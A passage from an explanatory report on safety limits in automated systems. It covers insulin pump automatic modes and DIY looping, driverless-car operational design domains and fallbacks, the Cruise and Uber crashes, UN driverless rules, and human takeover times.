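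Age and training made a large difference to how much people used automatic mode. The limbic, a medical news site, reports that among 276 users of the 670G, those aged 60 or over used it 85% of the time, compared with 71% for those under 18. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* describes a clinic that selected its young patients and trained them in stages. After a year, their automatic mode was on 85.6% of the time and none had dropped out. The limits were evidently bearable for some families, but a product that needs selected patients will not work for many others.

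### Were the limits too tight, or was the sensor too poor?

Later systems are much better at staying in automatic mode. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, 4,120 users of the 670G's successor spent 94.1% of their time in automatic mode. They left it 0.9 times a week on average, and the pump caused fewer than half of those exits. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports 1.2 exits a week in an earlier trial of the successor's algorithm. About a quarter of those exits happened at night, or roughly one every three weeks.

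*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* similarly reports a median of 94% for more than 9,000 people. But it covers only people with 12 consecutive months of use, so it can't show how many people stopped using the technology.

Medtronic changed several things at once in the successor. The new algorithm gives correction boluses automatically, stays in automatic mode more reliably and lets users choose a target as low as 100 mg/dL. Users can also choose the active insulin time, which is how long the algorithm counts a dose as still working. This setting acts as a limit on total insulin. Suppose a person took three units an hour ago and now needs 2.5 units, and the algorithm counts a dose as wearing off evenly. With a two-hour setting, 1.5 units are still active and the pump may add one. With a four-hour setting, 2.25 units are still active and it may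 add only 0.25.

The clearest evidence about a single limit concerns the glucose target. *Improved Glycemic Outcomes With Medtronic MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Delivery* (2021) summarises a randomised crossover trial in which a lower target on the same system increased time in range without increasing hypoglycaemia. The higher target therefore made treatment less effective without making it measurably safer, at least for those participants. The result does not prove that the 670G could have used the lower target safely, because its algorithm was different.

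A comparison of the two whole systems found a smaller difference than the usage figures might suggest. *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues, 2021) had participants use both in random order. According to a summary on an NHS site, the 113 participants spent about 43 minutes less per day with high glucose (3% of the day) on the newer system, with no increase in low glucose. But trial participants get more support than ordinary users, so such a trial probably understates the value of a system that people are less likely to abandon.

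Users of the 670G's successor stayed in automatic mode even though they still measured their blood sugar 3.4 times a day on average, so finger-pricks alone do not explain why people left the 670G. Frequent alarms and forced exits from automatic mode may have mattered more, since they interrupt sleep and make the work users have already done seem pointless.

The calibration rule also had a good reason. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* notes that the 670G's sensor needed two to four calibrations a day, and that its label required users to confirm a reading with a finger-prick before dosing from it. Dropping the rule while keeping that sensor might have caused overdoses. Participants in the Control-IQ trial, who had a different sensor, tested their blood a median of once every five days. Better sensing made this looser rule possible, so the effects of the rule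 and the sensor can't be fully separated. Medtronic had more room to improve the fallback, for example by letting the pump make smaller automatic changes for longer while it waited for a calibration.

### Doing without meal announcements

People forget to announce meals to the pump and often misjudge how much carbohydrate the meals contain. The 2026 review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* calls detecting unannounced meals one of the hardest remaining problems. Food can raise glucose within minutes, but insulin delivered under the skin takes much longer to reach its full effect. An algorithm that waits for glucose to rise must either let it run high or risk a later low by giving a larger dose on weaker evidence.

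*Fully closed-loop systems*, a January 2026 article, describes a test with 16 adolescents at a camp. They spent three days entering exact carbohydrates, three days describing each meal roughly, and three days not announcing meals at all. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions, and there were no serious adverse events. These results are encouraging, but the study was too small to detect modest differences, and adolescents are more closely supervised at camp than at home.

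*Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reports on 26 people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving dialysis. A system that did not need to be told about meals kept their glucose between 100 and 180 mg/dL for 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% under their usual treatment. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* adds that one episode of severely low glucose occurred during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. Many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, so these results may not carry over to type 1. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a planned 26-week trial of the same approach in 244 adults with type 2 diabetes.

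Recent US clearances have moved in this direction, though users still have to announce meals. Medtronic (2026) announced in February that the FDA had cleared the 780G for faster-acting insulins, which shorten the delay before a correction works and so can make looser limits safer. In November, MiniMed (2026), formerly Medtronic's diabetes business, announced clearance of a tubeless pump that can give a correction every five minutes and add insulin after some missed or underestimated meals. The company still describes its fully closed-loop system as investigational.

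### Systems that users build themselves

Some people with diabetes wrote their own open-source software, such as OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop, to connect existing sensors and pumps rather than wait for companies to loosen the limits. These systems still cap insulin, but users can choose the caps, the glucose target and how strongly the algorithm responds. A manufacturer has to choose settings that are safe for thousands of people, including those who ignore alarms, whereas an experienced user can fit the settings to one person and see the effect within days.

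*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed 558 Loop users, whose time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. Only 3% reported quitting, although another 11% stopped sending data and may also have quit. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a comparison of 30 people on open-source systems with 38 on the 670G. Time in range was 78.5% for the open-source group and 68.2% for the 670G group, with no significant difference in time spent low. People who build their own medical device are unusually motivated, so these studies can't show that wider limits caused the better results.

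Randomised trials deal with that problem better. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a crossover trial of AndroidAPS with 20 adults. Over four weeks, AndroidAPS performed about as well as commercial systems and raised no safety concerns. However, such a short trial could easily miss a rare overdose, and it tested the whole system rather than the effect of its wider limits alone.

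The FDA's first response, in May 2019, was to warn patients against combining devices that it had not authorised for use together, after one user had an insulin overdose. In January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of Loop from a non-profit organisation that took responsibility for testing and maintaining it. The agency was willing to accept the algorithm, but it wanted someone to be responsible for the complete system.

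Letting users widen the limits is easier to defend for an insulin pump than for most machines. The wearer is harmed whether the limits are too tight or too loose, and can judge which is worse. When a delivery company loosens its robot's limits, it gains the extra deliveries but pedestrians bear much of the risk. The argument is weaker for a young child, whose parents choose the settings, and for anyone who no longer notices the symptoms of low glucose.

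## Where may a driverless car decide alone, and what must it do at the boundary?

A driverless car that reaches a limit can't always hand control to a passenger, the way an insulin pump can hand it back to its wearer, because the passenger may be asleep or the car may have no steering wheel.

The SAE levels indicate who has to respond when a car reaches a limit:

| SAE level | Who responds at a limit |
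|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The driver, who has to watch the road all the time |
| 3 | A person who may look away but must take over on request |
| 4 | The car, which drives itself only in specified conditions |
| 5 | The car, which can drive wherever a competent person could |

According to an EU text on driver assistance (EUR-Lex), only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage. Level 3 still depends on a distracted person taking over in time. A Level 4 car needs a fallback that works without anyone on board.

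### The operational design domain

A car's operational design domain (ODD) is a set of conditions that must all hold at once. A hypothetical robotaxi might have these:

| Part | Limit | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped streets and expressways in one city | Compares its position with the map |
| Speed | Up to 90 km/h | Measures wheel speed |
| Weather and light | Sensors can detect a stopped car 100 metres ahead | Monitors sensor range |
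| Traffic | No junctions where police direct traffic by hand | Uses cameras and reports from the operator |
| Connectivity | Contact with the operator in the past 30 seconds | Counts heartbeats |

Most of these parts also appear in the UN rules adopted in June 2026. The law firm Sidley's guide to the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The drafting group left connectivity and other topics for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

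Software can reliably enforce limits on position and speed because both are easy to measure. Limits based on rain and traffic are harder to enforce because the car has to judge those conditions with the same sensors they interfere with.

### Limits in the software and limits in the manual

Some manufacturers use software to enforce limits on where a system may operate, while others only state those limits in the owner's manual. General Motors' Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system separate from the company's former Cruise robotaxis, works only on roads mapped in advance. Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering function as intended for limited-access highways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

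The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot set rules, examined this difference after two fatal crashes in Florida, in Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019. In each, a Tesla using Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road. Autopilot was not designed for roads with cross traffic.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB warned that drivers could misuse any system that did not restrict itself to suitable conditions, and recommended that manufacturers build in such restrictions. After the Delray Beach crash, it named Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked as a contributing cause. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, for having no way to check whether manufacturers had these safeguards.

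Tesla argued that operational design domain (ODD) limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable. But the NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on Autopilot, so they were unlikely to enforce its limits reliably. The case for making the car enforce its own limits is stronger at Level 4, where the occupants may not know what those limits are.

Enforced limits also stop a car from driving itself in places where it could do so safely. If a company updates its map every three months, a new motorway could stay off limits for that long. A map also doesn't show whether it is raining, so the car needs other ways to detect when it has left its operational design domain (ODD).

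### One trip into heavy rain

Suppose a storm begins while the robotaxi is travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) on an expressway in light rain. Before the storm, it needs 91 metres to stop, because it takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² on the wet road.

1. **Detection:** The sensors can now detect a stopped car only 60 metres ahead. Spray from a lorry can have the same effect for a moment, so the robotaxi slows down at once but waits for five seconds of poor readings before it ends the trip.
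2. **Decision:** The robotaxi calculates that it can stop within 60 metres if it drives at 72 km/h. It then compares three places to stop: its own lane, the shoulder and a side street off the next exit, 2 kilometres ahead.
3. **Manoeuvre:** It chooses the exit, moves to the slow lane and drives there at 72 km/h, which takes about 100 seconds.
4. **Minimal risk condition:** It parks in the side street, informs its passengers and the operator, and waits until its sensor range has stayed above 120 metres for ten minutes. The margin above the 100-metre limit prevents repeated switching.

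The robotaxi spends those 100 seconds outside its operational design domain (ODD), so its designers have to set the boundary early enough that the car can still reach the exit.

This reserve makes the car leave the expressway in some storms that it could have driven through slowly. A more flexible ODD would link speed to sensor range. It could permit 72 km/h with a range of 60 metres, and require the car to exit only when the range fell to 40 metres, where its safe speed would be 58 km/h. The draft guidance on the UN rules recognises that one ODD condition can depend on the value of another, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

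### Why stopping is not always safe

The term "minimal risk condition" can be misleading. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the safest option available.

| Where the car stops | When it is the best choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | The car can no longer steer or sense reliably, or a person may be underneath it | Another vehicle hits it from behind, or it blocks an ambulance |
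| On the shoulder | The car can change lanes safely and the shoulder is clear | Traffic passes close by, and passengers may step out into it |
| At a later safe place | The car can still drive reliably at a lower speed | The fault or the weather gets worse on the way |

If the robotaxi stops in its lane during the storm, a human driver may approach it at 90 km/h. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at the same 4 m/s² needs about 116 metres to stop. If the rain hides the robotaxi until it is 100 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 40 km/h. On a city street at 30 km/h, the same driver would need only 21 metres, so a stop in the lane would usually cause a delay rather than a crash.

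How long the robotaxi would be stopped in the lane matters too. If 900 vehicles an hour use the lane and a recovery crew takes 20 minutes to arrive, 300 vehicles will have to brake or swerve around it. Driving slowly for another 100 seconds to an exit 2 kilometres away is probably safer, as long as rain is the only problem. If the brakes were failing, stopping on the shoulder would be better.

### How Cruise's fallback injured a pedestrian

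After a collision, a short drive to the kerb can be dangerous. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco junction against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi had nobody on board.

Cruise (2024) later gave a California regulator the report that it and General Motors had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined their timelines to reconstruct what happened:

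| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
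| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the robotaxi |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The woman survived with severe injuries, according to Carrier Management (2024). Exponent found that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane.

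The robotaxi moved the second time to try to reach a minimal risk condition. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors behind this movement: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's location wrong. Pulling over might have been reasonable after a light scrape along the side, which is closer to what the software recorded.

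A simpler rule could have prevented the dragging despite all three errors. The software had detected a collision and braked because the unidentified object ahead might be a person. If Cruise had programmed its cars to stay still after any such collision until a remote operator checked the scene, the robotaxi would not have moved. Instead, it was already pulling over by the time the remote staff connected. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

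The robotaxi stopped dragging the woman only when it detected wheel slip, even though one camera had shown her feet and lower legs throughout. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Wheel speed is a crude measurement, but it did not depend on the software recognising a person.

Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. The total delay would probably be small. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Even if the cars had a collision every 50,000 miles, waiting two minutes after each would have blocked lanes for a total of three hours and twenty minutes over five million miles. Cars that were on a railway crossing or on fire would need an exception.

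Critics had attacked Cruise after its stalled cars blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this pressure could have led the company to favor moving over staying stopped in its design, though he presents no direct evidence that it did. If he is right, Cruise reduced needless stops in traffic by accepting more cases where a car moved when it should have stayed stopped.

The commissioned reports are also limited as evidence. Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, not the safety of its cars, and the public version of Exponent's analysis is partly redacted. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients included General Motors and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The timeline is more reliable than the explanations, because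 much of it comes from the car's recorded data and several details are unflattering to Cruise.

### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

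Neither version has an immediate effect everywhere. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. More than a fifth of the participating countries would have to object to block it. Under the other agreement, each country decides how much of the text to adopt, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

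The main requirements cover the car's limits, the evidence for its safety and what happens after it goes on sale:

- **ODD:** The manufacturer has to describe the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Under proposed guidance, authorities could test a car inside its ODD, at the boundary and outside it.
- **Fallback:** AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from a security company, distinguishes systems that need a person to take over on request from those that do not. If the person does not respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.
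- **Safety case:** The manufacturer has to present a structured argument, with evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful person.
- **Monitoring in service:** The manufacturer has to monitor its cars, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. The cars must store relevant data.

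Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system that covers the car's whole life, from development to use on the road.

The fallback rules leave important questions open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April note in which SAE pointed out that the draft neither required manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place nor defined an unsafe place. It also did not require a report if the car came into conflict with other traffic while reaching its minimal risk condition. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as a successful fallback. In September, a British paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs still raised questions about how to define the minimal risk condition, how to assess its risks and what a car must do afterwards.

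Monitoring works only if manufacturers report fully. According to Koopman, Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although more than 100 people at the company knew about it before the first meetings with regulators. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead the regulators, but it did not interview them. Stored data can expose such an omission if the authorities can get it without relying on the company to choose the clip.

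### Flexible rules or fixed pass marks?

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the UN rules depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session notes published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

There is a good case for this flexibility. A rule that every car must stop within 30 seconds of leaving its ODD might suit a slow city shuttle but force a lorry to stop inside a long tunnel. Manufacturers could also tune their software to pass a fixed set of tests without making it safer elsewhere. AAMVA (2026), an association of North American vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. The UN rules also have to work in countries with very different approval systems.

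The main objection is that "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold. One authority might approve a car that fails to find a safe stopping place once in every hundred attempts, while another allows only one failure in ten thousand, and both could claim to be applying the same rule. Another British paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no provisions for assessing them. China's representative said more work was needed and that her country's own rules would be more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

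A safety case also depends on which dangers its writers consider. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the robotaxi could have tracked the woman through the first collision. Engineers who dismissed that scenario would probably have left it out of a safety case. A fixed list of tests might easily have omitted it too, but after a crash, regulators can add the scenario to the list for every manufacturer.

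The UN forum has tried to make decisions more consistent through a guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among its papers for November 2026. The guidance explains the requirements but does not add new ones. Researchers are also looking for measurements that could support firmer thresholds. A European Commission paper tested several on driving records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). This is useful for monitoring, but a pass mark based on it alone would produce many false passes and false failures.

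Regulators could keep the flexible approach for driving in general and add fixed tests for a few fallbacks that every driverless car needs. For example, they could stage a collision that leaves a dummy partly under the car, and pass the car only if it stays still. They could also cut the car's sensor range without warning and check whether it stops somewhere they had approved in advance. These tests would set the same minimum for every manufacturer, though they would not prove that a car was safe overall. NHTSA could develop something similar for its voluntary guidance, since it is taking comments until July 2027 on topics that include behaviour after a crash.

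## Can a person take back control in time?

Level 2 and Level 3 cars both depend on people being able to return to driving quickly after a period of doing very little. Suppose a driver is reading a phone when the car detects roadworks ahead. The takeover has four stages:

| Stage | What the driver does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the alert and looks up | The alert is only a message on the dashboard, and the driver misses it |
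| Understanding | Sees that cones close the lane and a lorry is alongside | The driver sees the cones but not the lorry |
| Deciding | Chooses to brake and merge behind the lorry | The driver chooses to swerve |
| Acting | Puts down the phone, takes the wheel and brakes | The driver brakes too hard, or the phone slides under the pedals |

The stages can overlap, since a driver may grab the wheel before understanding why the alert sounded.

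### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and five used real cars. Takeover time was measured from the alert or hazard until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button.

Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 98 metres. This is the mean of 520 averages that studies reported for different groups and conditions. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave people little reason to hurry.

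Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent. They averaged 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or the researchers had told them to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds when they had plenty of time. A slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one, because drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors and adjust their seat first.

Comparisons within the same experiments show how much other conditions matter:

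| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for types of alert each come from five or fewer studies. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 48 metres further during the delay caused by holding a device. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

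The averages may be too optimistic for ordinary drivers because many participants had just practised taking over. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, whereas an ordinary driver may not have had to take over for months.

Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average driver. Some experiments left out participants who never responded, which makes average response times look better. If 100,000 cars each request one takeover a day and 99.9% of drivers respond in time, 100 cars a day must still handle the situation without timely help from the driver.

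### Touching the controls is only the start

A scale of takeover times does not show how safely drivers take over. A driver who grabbed the wheel after 1.5 seconds and swerved into a lorry would be recorded as faster than one who took 4 seconds, checked the mirror and braked gently behind it.

In several of the experiments, drivers who had little time or a heavy mental load reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too sharply. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their averages to set a safe time limit. They cite one review of 11 studies that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another of 17 studies that judged 10 seconds adequate, depending on the driver and the situation.

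### What happens if the driver does not respond?

Ten seconds is also the usual minimum in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping systems, the main form of Level 3 driving on motorways. A takeover under the regulation works like this:

1. The system issues a transition demand, its request for the driver to take over. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must do so early enough that the car could still stop in time.
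2. It keeps driving while it waits. Any built-in display the driver is using for something else switches off, and the alert becomes more insistent within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver takes control, the system switches off.
4. If the driver has not responded after at least 10 seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².
5. The driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

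The car can start slowing sooner after a severe failure, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. The first version of the regulation covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h.

The distances in the table are calculated for a car that keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². They are rounded to the nearest 10 metres.

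| Speed | Travelled while waiting | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 170 m | 30 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 260 m | 90 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 160 m | 520 m |

Ten seconds' warning is almost four times the average takeover time, so it should be enough for most alert drivers when the car can predict that it will reach the limit of what it can handle. But a car's sensors are unlikely to detect a stationary vehicle 520 metres away. At motorway speeds, the car has to handle sudden hazards itself, because even a driver who reacts quickly may be too late.

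A longer wait would give drivers who are slow to respond more time, but the system would have to issue its requests earlier, when it is less clear that help is needed. For example, it might needlessly ask a driver to take over 20 seconds before the car reaches a patch of fog thin enough to drive through. A shorter wait would avoid some of those requests, but more cars would stop in traffic.

### Where people can use Level 3 cars

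Level 3 cars are still rare, and two of the companies that sold them have dropped the system from some models. electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and planned to do the same with the EQS. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reports that Drive Pilot had been the only such system for personal cars in the United States. BMW dropped its version from the updated 7 Series, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

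China has moved the other way, approving two vehicle models for public roads in December 2025, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) describes the approval as allowing limited public use in designated areas.

| System | Where it works | Top speed | Status |
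|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Motorways | 95 km/h | Paused in 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Motorways with separated carriageways | 60 km/h | Dropped from the 2026 update |
| Pilot cars in Beijing | Designated highways and expressways | 80 km/h | Approved in December 2025 |
| Pilot cars in Chongqing | Congested traffic on designated roads | 50 km/h | Approved in December 2025 |

Carmakers are preparing more systems. BYD has a permit to test Level 3 driving at 120 km/h, but the permit does not cover sales (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). Volkswagen is testing its system in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). Ford and General Motors plan to launch systems in 2028 (TimesLIVE, *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028*,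 2026).

The limits on the early German systems made them hard to sell. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) says the systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, needed good weather and regularly switched themselves off. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 system is driving. Both companies now favour advanced Level 2 systems, which work on more roads but leave the driver responsible.

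A strict limit on Level 3 automation has helped push buyers towards Level 2, which has a weaker safeguard. A Level 3 car has to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, whereas a Level 2 car may never issue a request, because the driver is supposed to notice the problem first.

### The passive monitor in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and correct the software's mistakes. The NTSB found that the operator had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip.

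| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, but the software does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software recognises the danger but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Uber had programmed the one-second pause to prevent braking for false alarms. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Both choices reduced needless braking but relied on the operator to brake in time when the danger was real.

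The alert came too late to work as a takeover request, since even urgent takeovers average more than 2 seconds in simulators. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed how operators behaved, although it was able to.

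Paying someone to watch therefore did not reliably limit what the software did. A ten-second transition time would not have helped either, because the software did not detect that the operator needed to take over.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Tempe is a single case, but a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found a similar pattern in fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more of the work at one stage, or took on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

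The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by how automated they were and by each measure, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and −1 means they are exactly opposite.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
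| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but make people worse at recovering from a failure. The evidence on workload was mixed, and the average effect was only borderline.

The researchers found the largest effect where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the figure is much weaker evidence than it looks.

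The method also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so a slight deterioration could count as much as a disastrous one. The participants were students in all but four experiments, and some individual results contradicted the general pattern.

Jamieson and Skraaning's deeper objection is that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can predict their behaviour from their parts. If so, experiments on simplified tasks are a poor basis for predicting how people perform in a real control room. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off and argues that refining the model can answer some of the criticism.

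The driving evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Level 2 and Level 3 cars choose and carry out actions, so they are on the riskier side of the boundary, and holding a phone clearly slows takeovers. But 18 experiments, most of them with students, can't show how much worse an experienced driver becomes after a year with such a car.

### Do monitoring and warnings work?

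If drivers become passive, the car can check whether they are paying attention. Older systems sense small movements of the steering wheel, but these don't show that anyone is looking at the road, and some drivers have fooled the sensors by hanging a weight on the wheel. A camera that tracks the eyes is harder to fool, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

In October 2025, a car in assisted driving mode hit a broken-down lorry on an expressway in China's Jiangxi province and killed a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds and the car failed to detect the lorry. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 13 seconds. Investigators mainly blamed the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. An earlier warning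 might have made the driver look up, but addressing the car's failure would have required better detection of stationary lorries.

China's industry ministry put the penetration of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles at 70.5%, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. A mandatory Chinese standard for these systems takes effect in January 2027. From July 2027, a separate standard will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*. Drivers of the Level 3 pilot cars are already forbidden to close their eyes for long, unfasten their seat belts or leave their seats, and the car requests a takeover if they do.

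The evidence on how drivers behave is less clear than the rules suggest. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe conflicting studies. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation. Some found an unhelpful change in mental workload, while others found that workload differed little from manual driving. These studies examined the effect of automation itself, so they can't show whether warnings undo it.

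In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger Autopilot warnings and other controls on inattentive drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the change was adequate, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. Those crashes show that the warnings did not solve the problem, but without comparable crash rates before and after the update, we can't tell whether the warnings reduced it.

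People can also start to ignore warnings that come too often, as the pilots did with frequent terrain alerts. If a camera mistakes sunglasses for closed eyes several times a day, drivers will learn to silence the warning without thinking. A lockout, which disables the system after repeated inattention, gives drivers a stronger reason to respond. But it also hands all the driving to someone the car has just flagged as inattentive, so the system should stay on until it has brought the car to a safe stop or the driver is clearly alert.

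Carmakers could measure these effects by randomly assigning different warning and lockout rules to cars with the same software. They would need to count crashes per kilometre in both manual and assisted driving, because a strict lockout might only shift crashes from assisted to manual driving. Counting glances at the road would be quicker, but drivers could learn to pass the camera's checks without becoming any safer.

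### Keeping the driver involved

Shared control tries to keep drivers from becoming passive, rather than detecting when they have. The driver and the machine steer or brake together, so the driver's hands are already on the wheel when something goes wrong. This also keeps the driver involved in choosing actions, which the meta-analysis recommends where recovering from failures is a serious concern.

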